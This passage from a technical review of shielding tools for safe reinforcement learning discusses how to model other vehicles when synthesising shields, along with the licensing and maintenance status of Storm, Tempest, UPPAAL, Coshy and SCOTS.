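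To avoid this, the modeller can assume that the truck keeps its distance. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* uses what Pranger and Könighofer call "assume-guarantee reasoning", in which one agent's shield may rely on what other agents' shields guarantee. This suits a fleet in which every vehicle has a shield, but a human truck driver has none, so the assumption about the truck may be wrong.

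Assuming the worst case is also too pessimistic in dense traffic. A car in the next lane could swerve at any moment, and if the model includes this possibility without a probability, no strategy is safe. The modeller has to exclude such behaviour or give it a probability. In Tempest, an opponent could control the other car's braking while swerving is modelled as a random event. If the probability of a swerve is one in a million per step, it adds a risk of at most 0.00002 over 20 steps, which is below a threshold of 0.0001.

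The closest published experiment is another drone demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, in which a second drone tries to hit the first. The shielded agent never crashed and learned its task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed, though the unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned similar rewards. But the experiment had only one opponent, on a small grid. For a car in traffic, the modeller has to either leave some of the other cars out of the model or give up protection against some of what they might do.

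### Licences and maintenance

Storm is open source and actively maintained. Its latest release, 1.13.0, is available as source code, through Homebrew, as Debian packages and in a Docker container. Tempest and tempestpy are public copies of Storm and stormpy with additions, and Pranger and Könighofer say they regularly merge in changes from the originals. Tempest's users can therefore benefit from improvements to Storm, but they depend on a small group in Graz for everything specific to shields.

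UPPAAL is free only for non-commercial work by researchers and students at institutions that award academic degrees. According to UPPAAL's licence page, companies, national research agencies and private users need a commercial licence, as do academics working under contract to a non-academic institution. A company that wants to try shielding at no cost may therefore need a different tool. UPPAAL also needs an internet connection to fetch its licence.

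The last separate version of Tiga dates from 2014, but according to UPPAAL's feature list, UPPAAL 5 includes both Tiga's timed games and Stratego's learning, and the separate Stratego branch is about to end. The stable version, 5.0.0, came out in June 2023, according to UPPAAL's changelog. Coshy remains a separate download, and its second release, from 5 May 2026, still builds on a December 2023 beta of UPPAAL 5.1.

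SCOTS appears to be the least actively maintained of the four tools. The manual for version 0.2 dates from 2017, and newer work has gone into extensions by other groups, such as Mascot. Users will probably need to read and adapt the C++ code.
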